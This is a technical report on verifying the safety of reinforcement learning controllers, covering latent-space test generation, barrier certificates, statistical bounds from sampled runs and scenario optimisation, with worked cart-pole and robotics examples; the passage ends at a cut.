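# Generating test scenarios from learned latent spaces to verify the safety of reinforcement learning controllers

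## Controllers, safe regions and test scenarios

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. It is usually a neural network that turns an observation into an action, and its safety is hard to judge because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. It can balance a pole or steer a vehicle well in situations seen in training but fail in slightly different ones, so testers need to find those situations before they occur in use.

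One way to generate test scenarios starts with the controller's recorded states. A generative model learns to compress these states into short codes and to turn codes back into states. The space of codes is called the latent space. Engineers estimate which part of this space is safe for the controller, generate new test scenarios near the edge of the safe part, and train the controller further on them. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) combines these steps into one procedure with a statistical guarantee. Most of the techniques are older, and they are easiest to understand on a toy problem.

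### Cart-pole as a decision process

In cart-pole, a controller tries to keep a pole upright by pushing the cart it is hinged to along a frictionless track. The documentation page *Cart Pole* specifies the version in Gymnasium, a standard open-source collection of training environments. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. A run fails if the pole tips more than 12° to either side or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps. Every step earns a reward of 1.

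The general form of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which Prashant and Easwaran write as $(S, A, T, R, \gamma, H)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ (a probability density if states vary continuously). $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and $H$ is the length of a run. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\Pi$, also called a controller here, assigns an action to every state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. Prashant and Easwaran work in the model-free setting, where the learner has no formulas for $T$ or $R$ and must learn from the outcomes of its own actions.

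A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H)$ is the sequence of states from one run. If $P_S(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in $s_0$, the probability of the whole trajectory is

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau) = P_S(s_0)\prod_{i=0}^{H-1} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, \Pi(s_i)).$$

The trajectories that occur depend on where runs start and on what the controller and the environment do afterwards. Gymnasium draws each of the four starting values uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole always starts within about 3° of upright. A controller in training therefore encounters a pole at 9° and falling only after it has made a mistake. It makes fewer mistakes as it improves, so it rarely experiences near-failures by the time it is good enough to deploy. A tester can get around this by choosing where runs start, and Gymnasium lets the user widen the starting bounds on reset. A test scenario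 is a starting state, or a setting of the environment, in which the tester runs the controller to see whether it stays safe.

### Why safety belongs to the whole run

A controller's safety needs to be measured separately from its reward, because reward is only sometimes a good guide to safety. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. and found a correlation of −0.7 between how often an agent failed and how much reward it earned. But among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the least reward.

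Prashant and Easwaran use an indicator $U$ that assigns 1 to a safe trajectory and −1 to an unsafe one. For cart-pole, $U(\tau) = -1$ if the pole passes 12° or the cart passes 2.4 units at any step. A single state is enough to show this violation, so labelling states would also have worked. It would not work for their example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed. If the limit is 50 km/h over ten minutes, a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h at one moment could average 45 km/h or 65 km/h over the whole period, so that state alone doesn't show whether the vehicle broke the limit.

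Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, give a more general reason for labelling trajectories. Designers often do not know everything that safety depends on, so the state description leaves something out. People also find it easier to recognise an unsafe pattern in a recorded run than to give every state a numerical score. Low and Kumar call a trajectory safe only if every segment of it is safe. That rule fits cart-pole, but it can conflict with a limit on average speed. A run that averages 45 km/h over ten minutes may include one minute at 70, and the rule would label the whole run unsafe because of that minute. The two agree only if the limit applies to windows of fixed length.

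$U$ applies to trajectories, but the safe region is a set of states, those from which the controller satisfies the constraint with certainty or with a stated probability. If the constraint depends on history, one run through a state can satisfy it while another run through the same state violates it. Low and Kumar deal with this by training a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to summarise the past in a vector, which the controller receives along with the state. In their experiments, a controller without this summary could not fully comply with the constraint. Prashant and Easwaran encode one state at a time and add no such summary. Their experiments also begin by fixing a set of unsafe states, so the average-speed case seems to be a motivation for $U$ more than something they tested.

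### Proof, statistical verification and falsification

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that a cart-pole controller is safe. What she may claim depends on how she checked.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes formal verification as a white-box method that uses a mathematical model of the system either to find a failure or to prove that none exists. Such a proof covers every possible run, but the method is hard to scale. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker applied a method of this kind to cart-pole, with a fault added so that each push acted twice with probability 0.2. They split the starting states into boxes, used interval arithmetic to follow each box through the network and the physics, and solved the resulting finite model for the worst case. This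 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds for every start in a box, with no sampling error because nothing is sampled. But the method needs the equations of motion, and their 2020 implementation covered only 7 time steps, while a Gymnasium run lasts up to 500. Those 7 steps required about 75,000 abstract states and half an hour of computing. Later tools may well cover more steps.

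Statistical verification tests a random sample of starting states rather than all of them. The engineer runs the controller from each sampled state and counts the violations, treating the controller and its environment as a black box. She can then conclude, with confidence $1 - \delta$, that the violation probability is at most some $\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the probability of drawing a sample that gives a false bound. This does not rule out failures. The bound also applies only to the distribution she sampled from, so one obtained from poles that start within 3° of upright does not cover a pole that starts at 10°.

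Falsification is a search for a run that breaks the constraint. Random search is slow when failures are rare, so most methods guide the search with a graded score instead of the yes-or-no $U$. For the cart-pole's tilt limit, the score could be the smallest margin between the pole's angle and 12° over the run. The search repeatedly changes the scenario to shrink this margin, and a negative margin is a failure. One failing run is enough to show that the controller can break the constraint, but finding none doesn't prove that it is safe, since the search may have been poor. In practice, engineers deem a system safe when adequate exploration has found no failure, as Corso and colleagues note, but this is a decision about when to stop searching, not a proof. According to *Part-X*, a paper on test generation with probabilistic guarantees, falsification has been kept out of certification because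 it offers no guarantee after a finite number of tests.

A second weakness of falsification is that it tends to converge on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). A controller retrained on that failure may learn to avoid only that kind of accident.

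Prashant and Easwaran's procedure combines elements of all these approaches. Its search for troublesome states resembles falsification, and its barrier certificate (a function whose sign marks off the safe region) comes from proof-based methods. Its guarantee is statistical, so it does not prove that every run is safe.

### The variational autoencoder

The latent space comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a state $s$ and outputs a probability distribution over codes, $Q_\theta(z \mid s)$. This distribution is Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension of the latent space. The decoder takes a code $z$ and outputs a distribution over states, $P_\theta(s \mid z)$. Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of both networks. In Prashant and Easwaran's experiments, the input state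 is an image of the environment.

There is also a prior $p(z)$, the distribution that the codes ought to follow overall. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. (Prashant and Easwaran describe the prior as intractable. In the standard VAE the prior is a fixed choice, and it is the exact posterior, the true distribution of codes given a state, that nobody can compute; the encoder approximates it.) Training minimises, on average over the recorded states,

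$$L(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_\theta(z \mid s)}\big[\log P_\theta(s \mid z)\big] + w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\theta(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Training draws a code from the state's cloud, decodes it, and penalises the networks if the decoder assigns the original state a low probability; $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such draws. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, weighted by $w$. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. For Gaussian clouds, each latent dimension contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. The contribution is 0 for a cloud that matches the prior, 2 for one of the same width centred at 2, and about 1.8 for one centred at 0 but a tenth as wide.

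The two terms have opposing effects. With the reconstruction term alone, the encoder could shrink every cloud to a point and scatter the points far apart, and the decoder would produce implausible states for any code in between. The divergence term makes the clouds overlap, so a small step in latent space usually leads to a slightly different but still plausible state. If this term has too much weight, every state gets the same cloud and the codes carry no information. With $w = 1$, $L$ is the negative of the "evidence lower bound" (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability of the data under the model. Prashant and Easwaran set $w = 0.6$, which favours sharp reconstruction over a well-organised latent space, and $-L$ is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

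Nothing in this objective refers to safety. States get neighbouring codes because they look alike. Prashant and Easwaran rely on this when they look for new states that share visible features with known unsafe ones. Appearance is a reasonable guide for many purposes, but it may not be in cart-pole. A still image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity, so a pole swinging back up and a pole about to fall can have the same code, unless the observation includes several frames.

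### Why test near the border

The controller handles some starting states easily and is bound to fail from others, such as a pole tilted at 11° and falling fast. Tests that start deep inside either group mostly confirm what the engineer already believes. The informative starting states lie between the two groups.

Random tests rarely start near the border. If 1% of starts lie there, 1,000 random runs include about 10 of them. If the controller fails from one in five of those starts and from nowhere else, the 1,000 runs produce 2 failures on average, and about one time in seven they produce none. A generator that targets the border would produce around 200 failures in the same number of runs. Random sampling would take about 100,000 runs to test as many border starts. However, the 20% failure rate in targeted tests doesn't describe ordinary use, where the controller fails 0.2% of the time.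 Border tests are useful for finding failures and training on them, but a guarantee about ordinary use still requires ordinary sampling or a correction for the targeting.

Tappler and colleagues define the boundary exactly. A bad state is one from which every possible policy ends in failure, and a boundary state is one that is not yet bad but has some action that may lead to a bad state. They found boundary states by letting a search algorithm play Super Mario Bros. and noting where it had to backtrack, then put trained agents there. The most reliable agent failed about 10% of these tests, and the least reliable about 38%. Their main results don't include a comparable failure rate for random starts, so it is unclear how much targeting boundary states helped. They deliberately ran no tests from bad states, because an agent there will fail no matter what it has learned.

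That border is set by the game, though, whereas the border of a safe region also depends on the particular controller. This controller fails from the states between the two borders, but a better one would survive, so those are the states worth retraining on. Testing along a border can also miss failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) criticises the boundary-state method because it relies on one successful run passing near every kind of danger, which may not happen in a complex environment. Similarly, tests along the edge of an estimated safe region will not find a pocket of failures inside it that the recorded runs never reached.

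Engineers train the controller and record the states it passes through. They train a VAE on those states, encode the recorded trajectories, and use the codes and the labels $U$ to fit two barrier certificates, one strict and one generous, along with bounds on the violation probability. They then pick codes that lie between the two borders, decode them into states, and use those to choose new starting states for further training. Retraining changes the controller and its trajectories, so the old bounds no longer apply, and the engineers record new runs and verify again.

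## Barrier certificates, proved and sampled

A barrier certificate can show that a controller is safe from a whole region of starting states, whereas a single run tests only one. The certificate is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that the system can never move from a state where $B \ge 0$ to one where $B < 0$. If $B$ is nonnegative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, no run can become unsafe.

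Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). A barrier certificate resembles an older tool, the Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy. If its value keeps falling, the system must settle down. In this report, $B \ge 0$ always means safe. Many authors use negative values for safe states, so their formulas appear here with the signs changed.

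### The conditions and the proof

Let $S_0$ be the set of starting states and $S_u$ the set of unsafe states. For a state $s$, let $s'$ stand for any state that can come next when the controller acts. $B$ is a barrier certificate if

1. $B(s) \ge 0$ for every $s$ in $S_0$ (the start condition);
2. $B(s) < 0$ for every $s$ in $S_u$ (the unsafe condition);
3. $B(s') \ge 0$ whenever $B(s) \ge 0$ (the step condition).

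These conditions imply safety. For any run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the start condition gives $B(s_0) \ge 0$. The step condition then gives $B(s_1) \ge 0$, therefore $B(s_2) \ge 0$, and so on for every later state. $B$ is negative at every unsafe state, so the run never contains one.

The proof covers runs of any length, whereas Bacci and Parker's method covered only 7 steps of cart-pole. The engineer has to check only one step, but for every state in the region. Finding $B$ is difficult, and the system may still be safe even if she fails to find one.

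Many methods use a stronger step condition that is easier to compute with. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, require

$$B(s') \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(s)$$

for some constant $\lambda$ above 0 and at most 1. The right side is nonnegative whenever $B(s)$ is, so the original step condition follows. This version is a single inequality with no "whenever" in it, but it has to hold at every state. Where $B$ is negative, it forces $B$ to rise towards 0, which is a demand on states that the system may never visit. Some valid certificates fail it for that reason.

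### An example with one variable

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, and controller and environment together produce

$$x' = 0.9x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.05,$$

where $w$ is a disturbance. Runs start with $|x| \le 0.5$, and states with $|x| > 1$ are unsafe. Try $B(x) = c - |x|$. The start condition holds if $c \ge 0.5$, and the unsafe condition holds if $c \le 1$. For the step condition, take a state with $|x| \le c$. The next state satisfies $|x'| \le 0.9c + 0.05$, which is at most $c$ exactly when $c \ge 0.5$. So every $c$ from 0.5 to 1 gives a valid certificate.

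These certificates all prove the same claim about the same system, but their regions have different borders. The state $x = 0.8$ lies inside the region for $c = 1$ but outside it for $c = 0.5$, although no run from that state ever becomes unsafe. A certificate's border is therefore not necessarily the border of the safe region, and a tester who searches for unsafe runs just outside the certificate's border may find none.

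If the disturbance can be as large as 0.12, the step condition becomes $0.9c + 0.12 \le c$, which requires $c \ge 1.2$, while the unsafe condition still requires $c \le 1$. No certificate of this form exists, nor does one of any other form, because the system is unsafe. Twelve consecutive disturbances of 0.12 take the state from 0.5 to 1.002.

### When disturbances are random

Twelve maximal pushes in a row may be very unlikely, and a certificate can take that into account. In the version that Zhi and colleagues use, converted to the present signs, $B$ is at most 1 everywhere and at most 0 on unsafe states. The step condition applies only on average: from every state that is not unsafe, $\mathbb{E}[B(s')] \ge B(s)$. Then

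$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the run from } s_0 \text{ never becomes unsafe}) \ge B(s_0).$$

The proof uses the shortfall $1 - B$, which is never negative. If we stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, the average shortfall can't grow, so it stays at or below $1 - B(s_0)$. Each unsafe run has a shortfall of at least 1, so the fraction of runs that become unsafe is at most $1 - B(s_0)$. For example, runs from a starting state with $B = 0.97$ fail at most 3% of the time. The value of $B$ matters as well as its sign, since at $B = 0$ the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

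A noisy system often can't be guaranteed to stay safe forever. If $w$ is uniform between −0.12 and 0.12, a long enough streak of large pushes will eventually occur, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero. An engineer can instead let $B$ fall by a small amount $\lambda$ per step on average. By the same argument, the probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is then at least $B(s_0) - \lambda T$.

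For the same system, this bound depends strongly on the choice of $B$. With $B = 1 - x^2$, the average fall is at most 0.0048 per step, so from $x = 0.5$ the probability of surviving 100 steps is at least $0.75 - 0.48 = 0.27$. With $B = 1 - x^4$, the average fall is at most about 0.00044, and the guarantee rises to 0.89. Even 0.89 underestimates the true probability, because $x$ soon settles around 0, with typical excursions of about 0.16.

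Zhi and colleagues deal with this by estimating the safety probability in simulation and training the certificate to bring its bound close to the estimate. Their bounds were up to 47.5% tighter than with ordinary training. The randomness in their systems comes from the sensors, so the controller acts on a perturbed reading while the system evolves from its true state. They first look for a certificate that proves safety outright, then for one that bounds the probability of safety over unlimited time. If that bound is too weak to be useful, they look for one that covers a fixed number of steps.

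### Training a certificate and checking it with a solver

In the example, a good guess for $B$ was enough. When the controller is a neural network, a simple formula may not fit the safe region, and a polynomial search can miss a certificate that exists. Researchers therefore often make $B$ a second neural network. They train it to satisfy the conditions on sampled states, then use a solver to check the conditions on all states.

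Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, did this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The craft's state is its position and velocity in two dimensions, and its speed limit falls as it approaches the target. To prove both that the craft never breaks the speed limit and that it eventually docks, they strengthened the step condition to require $B(s') \ge B(s) + \kappa$, for a small positive $\kappa$, from any state with $B \ge 0$ outside the docking area. Since $B$ has an upper limit, it cannot keep rising, so the craft must reach the docking area.

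Training penalises violations of the conditions. Each sampled starting state adds $\max(0,\, m_1 - B(s))$ to the loss, and each sampled state where $B(s) \ge 0$ adds $\max(0,\, m_2 + \kappa - (B(s') - B(s)))$. The small margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ push the network to satisfy the conditions by slightly more than required. The unsafe condition needs no training because Mandal and colleagues fix $B$ at a negative constant on all unsafe states. They also fix it at a high constant in the docking area.

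A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the conditions. To check the remaining states, they used Marabou, a neural network solver that either finds a state that breaks a condition or proves that none exists. If it found one, they sampled more states nearby, retrained both the controller and the certificate, and ran the solver again. The final proof therefore applies to the retrained controller, not the original. This works for building a safe controller, but it doesn't show whether an existing controller is safe.

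The method worked on small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons in the controller and two of 30 in the certificate. Without the fixed values, only one training attempt produced a proof within 12 hours, for the smallest starting region. With them, the method succeeded for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but not for 4. Mandal and colleagues then trained a chain of controllers, each steering the craft into the region where the next has a certificate. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis and took a little under six hours of computing.

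The proof requires a formula for the dynamics, because the step condition contains the next state $s'$ and the solver has to check that condition for infinitely many states at once. Such a formula exists for the spacecraft, since the standard equations of relative orbital motion have an exact solution. There is no comparable formula for the next image from a vehicle's camera. If a formula only approximates the dynamics, the proof may not hold for the actual machine.

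In the more recent *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann verify policies without barrier certificates. They group states into abstract ones, compute a map that includes every transition the policy can cause, and refine the map where it is too coarse. This extends their earlier method, which handled systems without probabilities. Other researchers keep the certificate but check it with random samples. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, place *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) in this group. Researchers can use sampling to check one of the certificate's conditions or all of them, and the guarantee depends heavily on which they sample.

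### Known equations, sampled starting states

The mildest use of sampling keeps the equations of motion and relaxes only the start condition. Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, applied it to systems that move continuously and sometimes jump from one mode to another. They require the following:

- $B < 0$ on every unsafe state. This is exact.
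- $dB/dt \ge -\lambda B$ along the motion, for every state and every permitted disturbance. This is also exact, and it prevents $B$ from crossing below 0.
- $B$ after a jump is at least $\sigma$ times $B$ before it, for some $\sigma \ge 0$. This is exact too.
- $B \ge 0$ on at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the starting states, with confidence $1 - \delta$. This is the only statistical condition.

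Because the conditions are exact, any starting state with $B \ge 0$ is guaranteed to be safe for all time under every permitted disturbance. Statistics are needed only to estimate how many starting states meet this condition. To do this, the engineer draws starting states at random and evaluates $B$ on them, without running any simulations.

Xue and colleagues make $B$ a polynomial with unknown coefficients. They divide the state space into boxes and use interval arithmetic to turn each exact condition into linear inequalities on the coefficients. They add the sampled starting states, find the coefficients by linear programming, and count the samples on which $B$ is negative. For a damped pendulum, they found no certificate when they tried to satisfy every condition exactly. With 10,000 sampled starting states, they found one that was negative on 180 of them.

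The published bounds are too optimistic, however. For $k > 0$ negative samples out of $N$, the paper's formula is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left(k + L + \sqrt{L^2 + 2kL}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With $k = 180$ and $\delta = 10^{-12}$ this gives 0.031. Xue and colleagues report 0.021, which is the value without the square root. The same error affects their results for a model of two connected water tanks, where 0.359 should be 0.403 and 0.004 should be 0.007. They present the 0.359 bound as tighter than the 0.394 from Hoeffding's inequality, but the corrected bound is looser. They also use the same samples to choose the polynomial and to test it, while the formula applies to a polynomial fixed in advance. Testing on a fresh set of starting states would solve this with very little computation, since each test only requires evaluating a polynomial.

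The water tanks also show that a large $\varepsilon$ can come from a coarse calculation even when the system is safe. When Xue and colleagues treated the unsafe region as one box, $B$ was negative on 3,559 of the 10,000 samples. When they divided it into 25 boxes, the number fell to 9, and with 100 boxes it fell to 0. An exact solver then confirmed that the last certificate was valid for every starting state, so the 3,559 negative values were due only to the coarseness of the first calculation.

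### Unknown equations, sampled runs

Engineers often have a simulator or a robot but no usable equations. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, start from a $B$ chosen by hand. Their main test case was the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that share a floor. Here $B$ is the distance between the two closest robots minus the smallest distance allowed. The engineer must be able to measure $B$ and start runs from random positions with random goals, but doesn't need to know anything about the controller or the physics.

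Akella and Ames compute the ratio $B(s_{t+1}) / |B(s_t)|$ for each recorded step and call the smallest ratio $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is negative, some step ended with the robots too close, and the engineer has a counterexample. If $\gamma$ is at least 0, they apply scenario optimisation, which imposes a condition on $N$ random samples and bounds the probability that a new sample violates it.

In the simulator, they ran three robots 100 times for 100 steps each. The result was $\gamma \approx 0.953$, so $B$ never lost more than about 5% of its value in one step. From this they concluded, with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$, that a run breaks the distance limit with probability at most 0.0014. On the real robots, 100 runs gave $\gamma = -3.057$, because in one run the robots came too close. The method detected that failure, and the result showed that a guarantee for the simulator doesn't carry over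 to the hardware.

The 0.0014 figure treats the 10,000 recorded steps as independent samples, but steps within a run depend on one another, so the 100 runs don't support it. Bad steps are also rarer than bad runs. If every run had exactly one bad step in 100, only 1% of steps would be bad, but every run would be unsafe. When each run counts as one sample, 100 clean runs support a bound of about 0.13 at the same confidence. Akella and Ames also tested a four-legged robot among obstacles and reported a bound of 0.0019 from 12.5 minutes of data, but the 50 runs in that data support a bound of only about 0.24.

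The simulated robots are probably much safer than 0.13 suggests, though the first 100 runs don't show this. Akella and Ames simulated another 50,000 runs and estimated from those that the violation probability is about zero.

The method's barrier certificate is also weaker than its name implies. $\gamma$ is nonnegative exactly when no sampled step ends with $B$ below 0, so a pass means only that the engineer saw no violation. The value of $\gamma$ also describes how quickly the safety margin shrank in the worst step, which helps with diagnosis but does not strengthen the guarantee.

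Singh and Easwaran's *PAS* brought scenario optimisation to the verification of reinforcement learning policies. Prashant and Easwaran describe this approach as building a certificate from sampled trajectories. In that form, it requires independent runs of the policy from a fixed distribution of starting states and bounds, with confidence $1 - \delta$, the violation probability of new runs from the same distribution. Easwaran also co-authored the 2019 work on hybrid systems, and his 2026 procedure with Prashant moves the certificate from physical states to latent codes.

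### Guarantees for a single step

Wu and colleagues, again including Easwaran, assume even less. Their method requires neither the dynamics nor the distribution of the disturbances to be known. It also doesn't need a bound on how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to another, which earlier methods for unknown noisy systems relied on. It does require knowing the safe set and observing one step from states drawn uniformly from it. The resulting guarantee covers one step. With confidence $1 - \delta$, for at least a fraction $1 - \alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set, the next state is also in the safe set with probability at least $1 - \alpha_2$.

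The guarantee has two probability limits, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, because both the state and the disturbance are random. Suppose both limits are 5%. If more than 5% of states each had more than a 5% chance of leaving the safe set, then more than 0.25% of all random steps would leave it. So it is enough to show that at most 0.25% do. Wu and colleagues do this by fitting a function $B$ that is nonnegative inside the safe set and −1 outside, with the condition $B(s') \ge \gamma B(s) - \xi$ on every sampled step. They make the slack $\xi$ as small as possible and accept the system if $\xi$ reaches 0.

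But this test, too, amounts to counting, because the system passes exactly when no sampled step leaves the safe set. If none does, the function that is 0 throughout the set satisfies every condition with no slack, but a single exit makes that impossible for any function of this kind. For a two-dimensional example with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Wu and colleagues use 15,053 sampled steps. Counting exits directly and finding none would support the same guarantee after 5,520 steps.

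One of their examples shows how passing a sampled test differs from a proof. Some rare disturbances can push the system out of its safe set, so no exact certificate exists, and a solver that was given the equations was correct to find none. The system still passed the sampled test, which was reasonable because a billion simulated steps produced no exit.

The function matters more in another of their methods, which uses the averaged step condition for random systems. The guaranteed probability of staying in the safe set for one step is $B(s) - \lambda$, so it can vary by state, unlike a bound from a single overall count. In a predator–prey model where ordinary disturbances often cause exits, the strict test fails but this method still gives usable bounds. The method needs far more data, and the two-dimensional example took 3,764 states with 1,357 disturbances each, or about 5 million steps.

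Wu and colleagues also correct a theorem from a 2020 paper by Xue, Easwaran and others, which used the same samples in both layers of a guarantee. The proof by Wu and colleagues uses newly sampled disturbances for the inner layer.

They suggest applying the one-step guarantee again at every time step, but that gives much less than a guarantee for the whole run. A system with a 0.95 probability of staying safe at each step would stay safe for 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. The states that a controller reaches are also not uniformly distributed, so a run may spend much of its time among the 5% of states that the guarantee leaves out. A barrier certificate extends the one-step guarantee to a whole run only if the step condition holds at every state the run can reach, and sampled steps alone cannot establish that.

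## What a finite number of test runs can guarantee

To get a guarantee about whole runs, an engineer runs the trained controller $N$ times from independently drawn starting states and counts the failures. These two numbers determine how small a violation probability she can claim.

### When no run fails

Let $p$ be the controller's true violation probability. A single run is safe with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent runs are all safe with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, this is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The engineer therefore picks $N$ large enough that

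$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A controller that fails more often than $\varepsilon$ then has at most a probability $\delta$ of getting through all $N$ runs without a failure.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the formula gives $6.908/0.01005 = 687.3$, so she needs 688 runs. For $\varepsilon$ of one in a million and the same $\delta$, she needs about 6.9 million runs, which would take 80 days at one second per run. Raising the confidence by lowering $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the 688 runs to 1,375, whereas lowering $\varepsilon$ by the same factor requires about a thousand times as many.

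The 99.9% confidence describes the test, not the probability that a controller that passed is good. That probability also depends on how many of the controllers engineers test are bad.

If $k$ of the runs fail, the engineer can claim any $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

The left side is the probability that a controller with violation probability $\varepsilon$ fails at most $k$ times in $N$ runs. The smallest such $\varepsilon$ is the plain binomial limit. With one failure, she needs 920 runs instead of 688 to claim $\varepsilon = 0.01$. She also has to fix $N$ in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good gives a bad controller several chances to pass, and the probability of a false claim can then exceed $\delta$.

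This calculation works for anything she fixed before the runs, such as the controller. It doesn't work for a barrier certificate she fitted to the same runs, because fitting tends to select certificates that match those runs by chance. Scenario optimisation corrects for this.

### Chance constraints and their sampled replacement

Let $\phi$ be a list of $d$ adjustable numbers, such as the coefficients of a certificate, and let $J(\phi)$ be a cost to minimise. Let $\omega$ be a random case, such as one run, and let $\Phi_\omega$ be the set of all $\phi$ that satisfy the constraint in that case. A chance-constrained program asks for

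$$\min_\phi J(\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\phi \in \Phi_\omega) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The solution may violate the constraint in some cases, as long as those cases have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) traces the idea to a 1950s paper on planning heating oil. Chance-constrained programs are usually hard to solve exactly. The engineer may not know the distribution of $\omega$, and the values of $\phi$ that satisfy the chance constraint can form an awkward shape even when every $\Phi_\omega$ is simple.

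The sampled program replaces the probability with $N$ independent cases $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_N$. The engineer may discard $k$ of them, and then solves

$$\min_\phi J(\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi \in \Phi_{\omega_i} \text{ for each of the } N-k \text{ remaining cases.}$$

An example from Campi and Garatti shows why discarding samples helps. Suppose $\omega$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants the smallest threshold that $\omega$ exceeds at most 20% of the time, which is exactly 0.8. With 15 samples and no discards, the engineer's threshold is the largest sample, and $\omega$ exceeds it more than 20% of the time with probability $0.8^{15}$, about 3.5%. But this threshold is usually too cautious, since $\omega$ exceeds it only 6% of the time on average. With 552 samples, the engineer can discard the 93 largest at the same 3.5% risk. On average, $\omega$ then exceeds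 the threshold 17% of the time, so the threshold is closer to 0.8.

### The sampling-and-discarding theorem

Let $V(\phi) = \mathbb{P}(\phi \notin \Phi_\omega)$ be the probability that $\phi$ violates the constraint in a new case, and let $\phi^*$ be the solution of the sampled program. Campi and Garatti prove that if

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta,$$

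then $V(\phi^*) \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $N$ samples. Here $N$ counts all the samples, including discarded ones, $k$ is the number of discards, and $d$ is the number of fitted parameters. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the future cases.
- The problem is convex. If two settings of $\phi$ satisfy the constraint in some case, every setting on the straight line between them does too, and the cost $J$ is also convex.
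- Every version of the program with finitely many constraints has exactly one solution, and the settings that satisfy its constraints fill a region with some volume.
- The final solution violates every constraint that the engineer discarded.

The last assumption rules out discarding cases that made no difference. Otherwise she may choose the discards by any rule, and she doesn't need to know the distribution of $\omega$. The PAC barrier certificates of Xue and colleagues and the procedure of Prashant and Easwaran both rely on this theorem. A certificate in latent space therefore has the guarantee only if its fitting problem meets the assumptions and all the runs come from the current controller.

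Campi and Garatti illustrate the trade-off by fitting a cubic curve to 2,000 random points, with a band around it that should contain the next point. The curve and band together have five parameters, and $\delta$ is $10^{-10}$. With no points discarded, the band is 6.08 wide, and a new point falls outside it with probability at most 0.017. Discarding 90 points narrows the band to 2.06 but raises the limit to 0.097. The discarded points are 4.5% of the data, so the new limit is about twice the observed rate.

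They compare ten possible numbers of discards before choosing one. Each comparison adds a chance of error, so the values of $\delta$ must be summed, here to $10^{-9}$. Summing them is much safer than computing the limit for one choice and ignoring the others.

### What the binomial coefficient pays for

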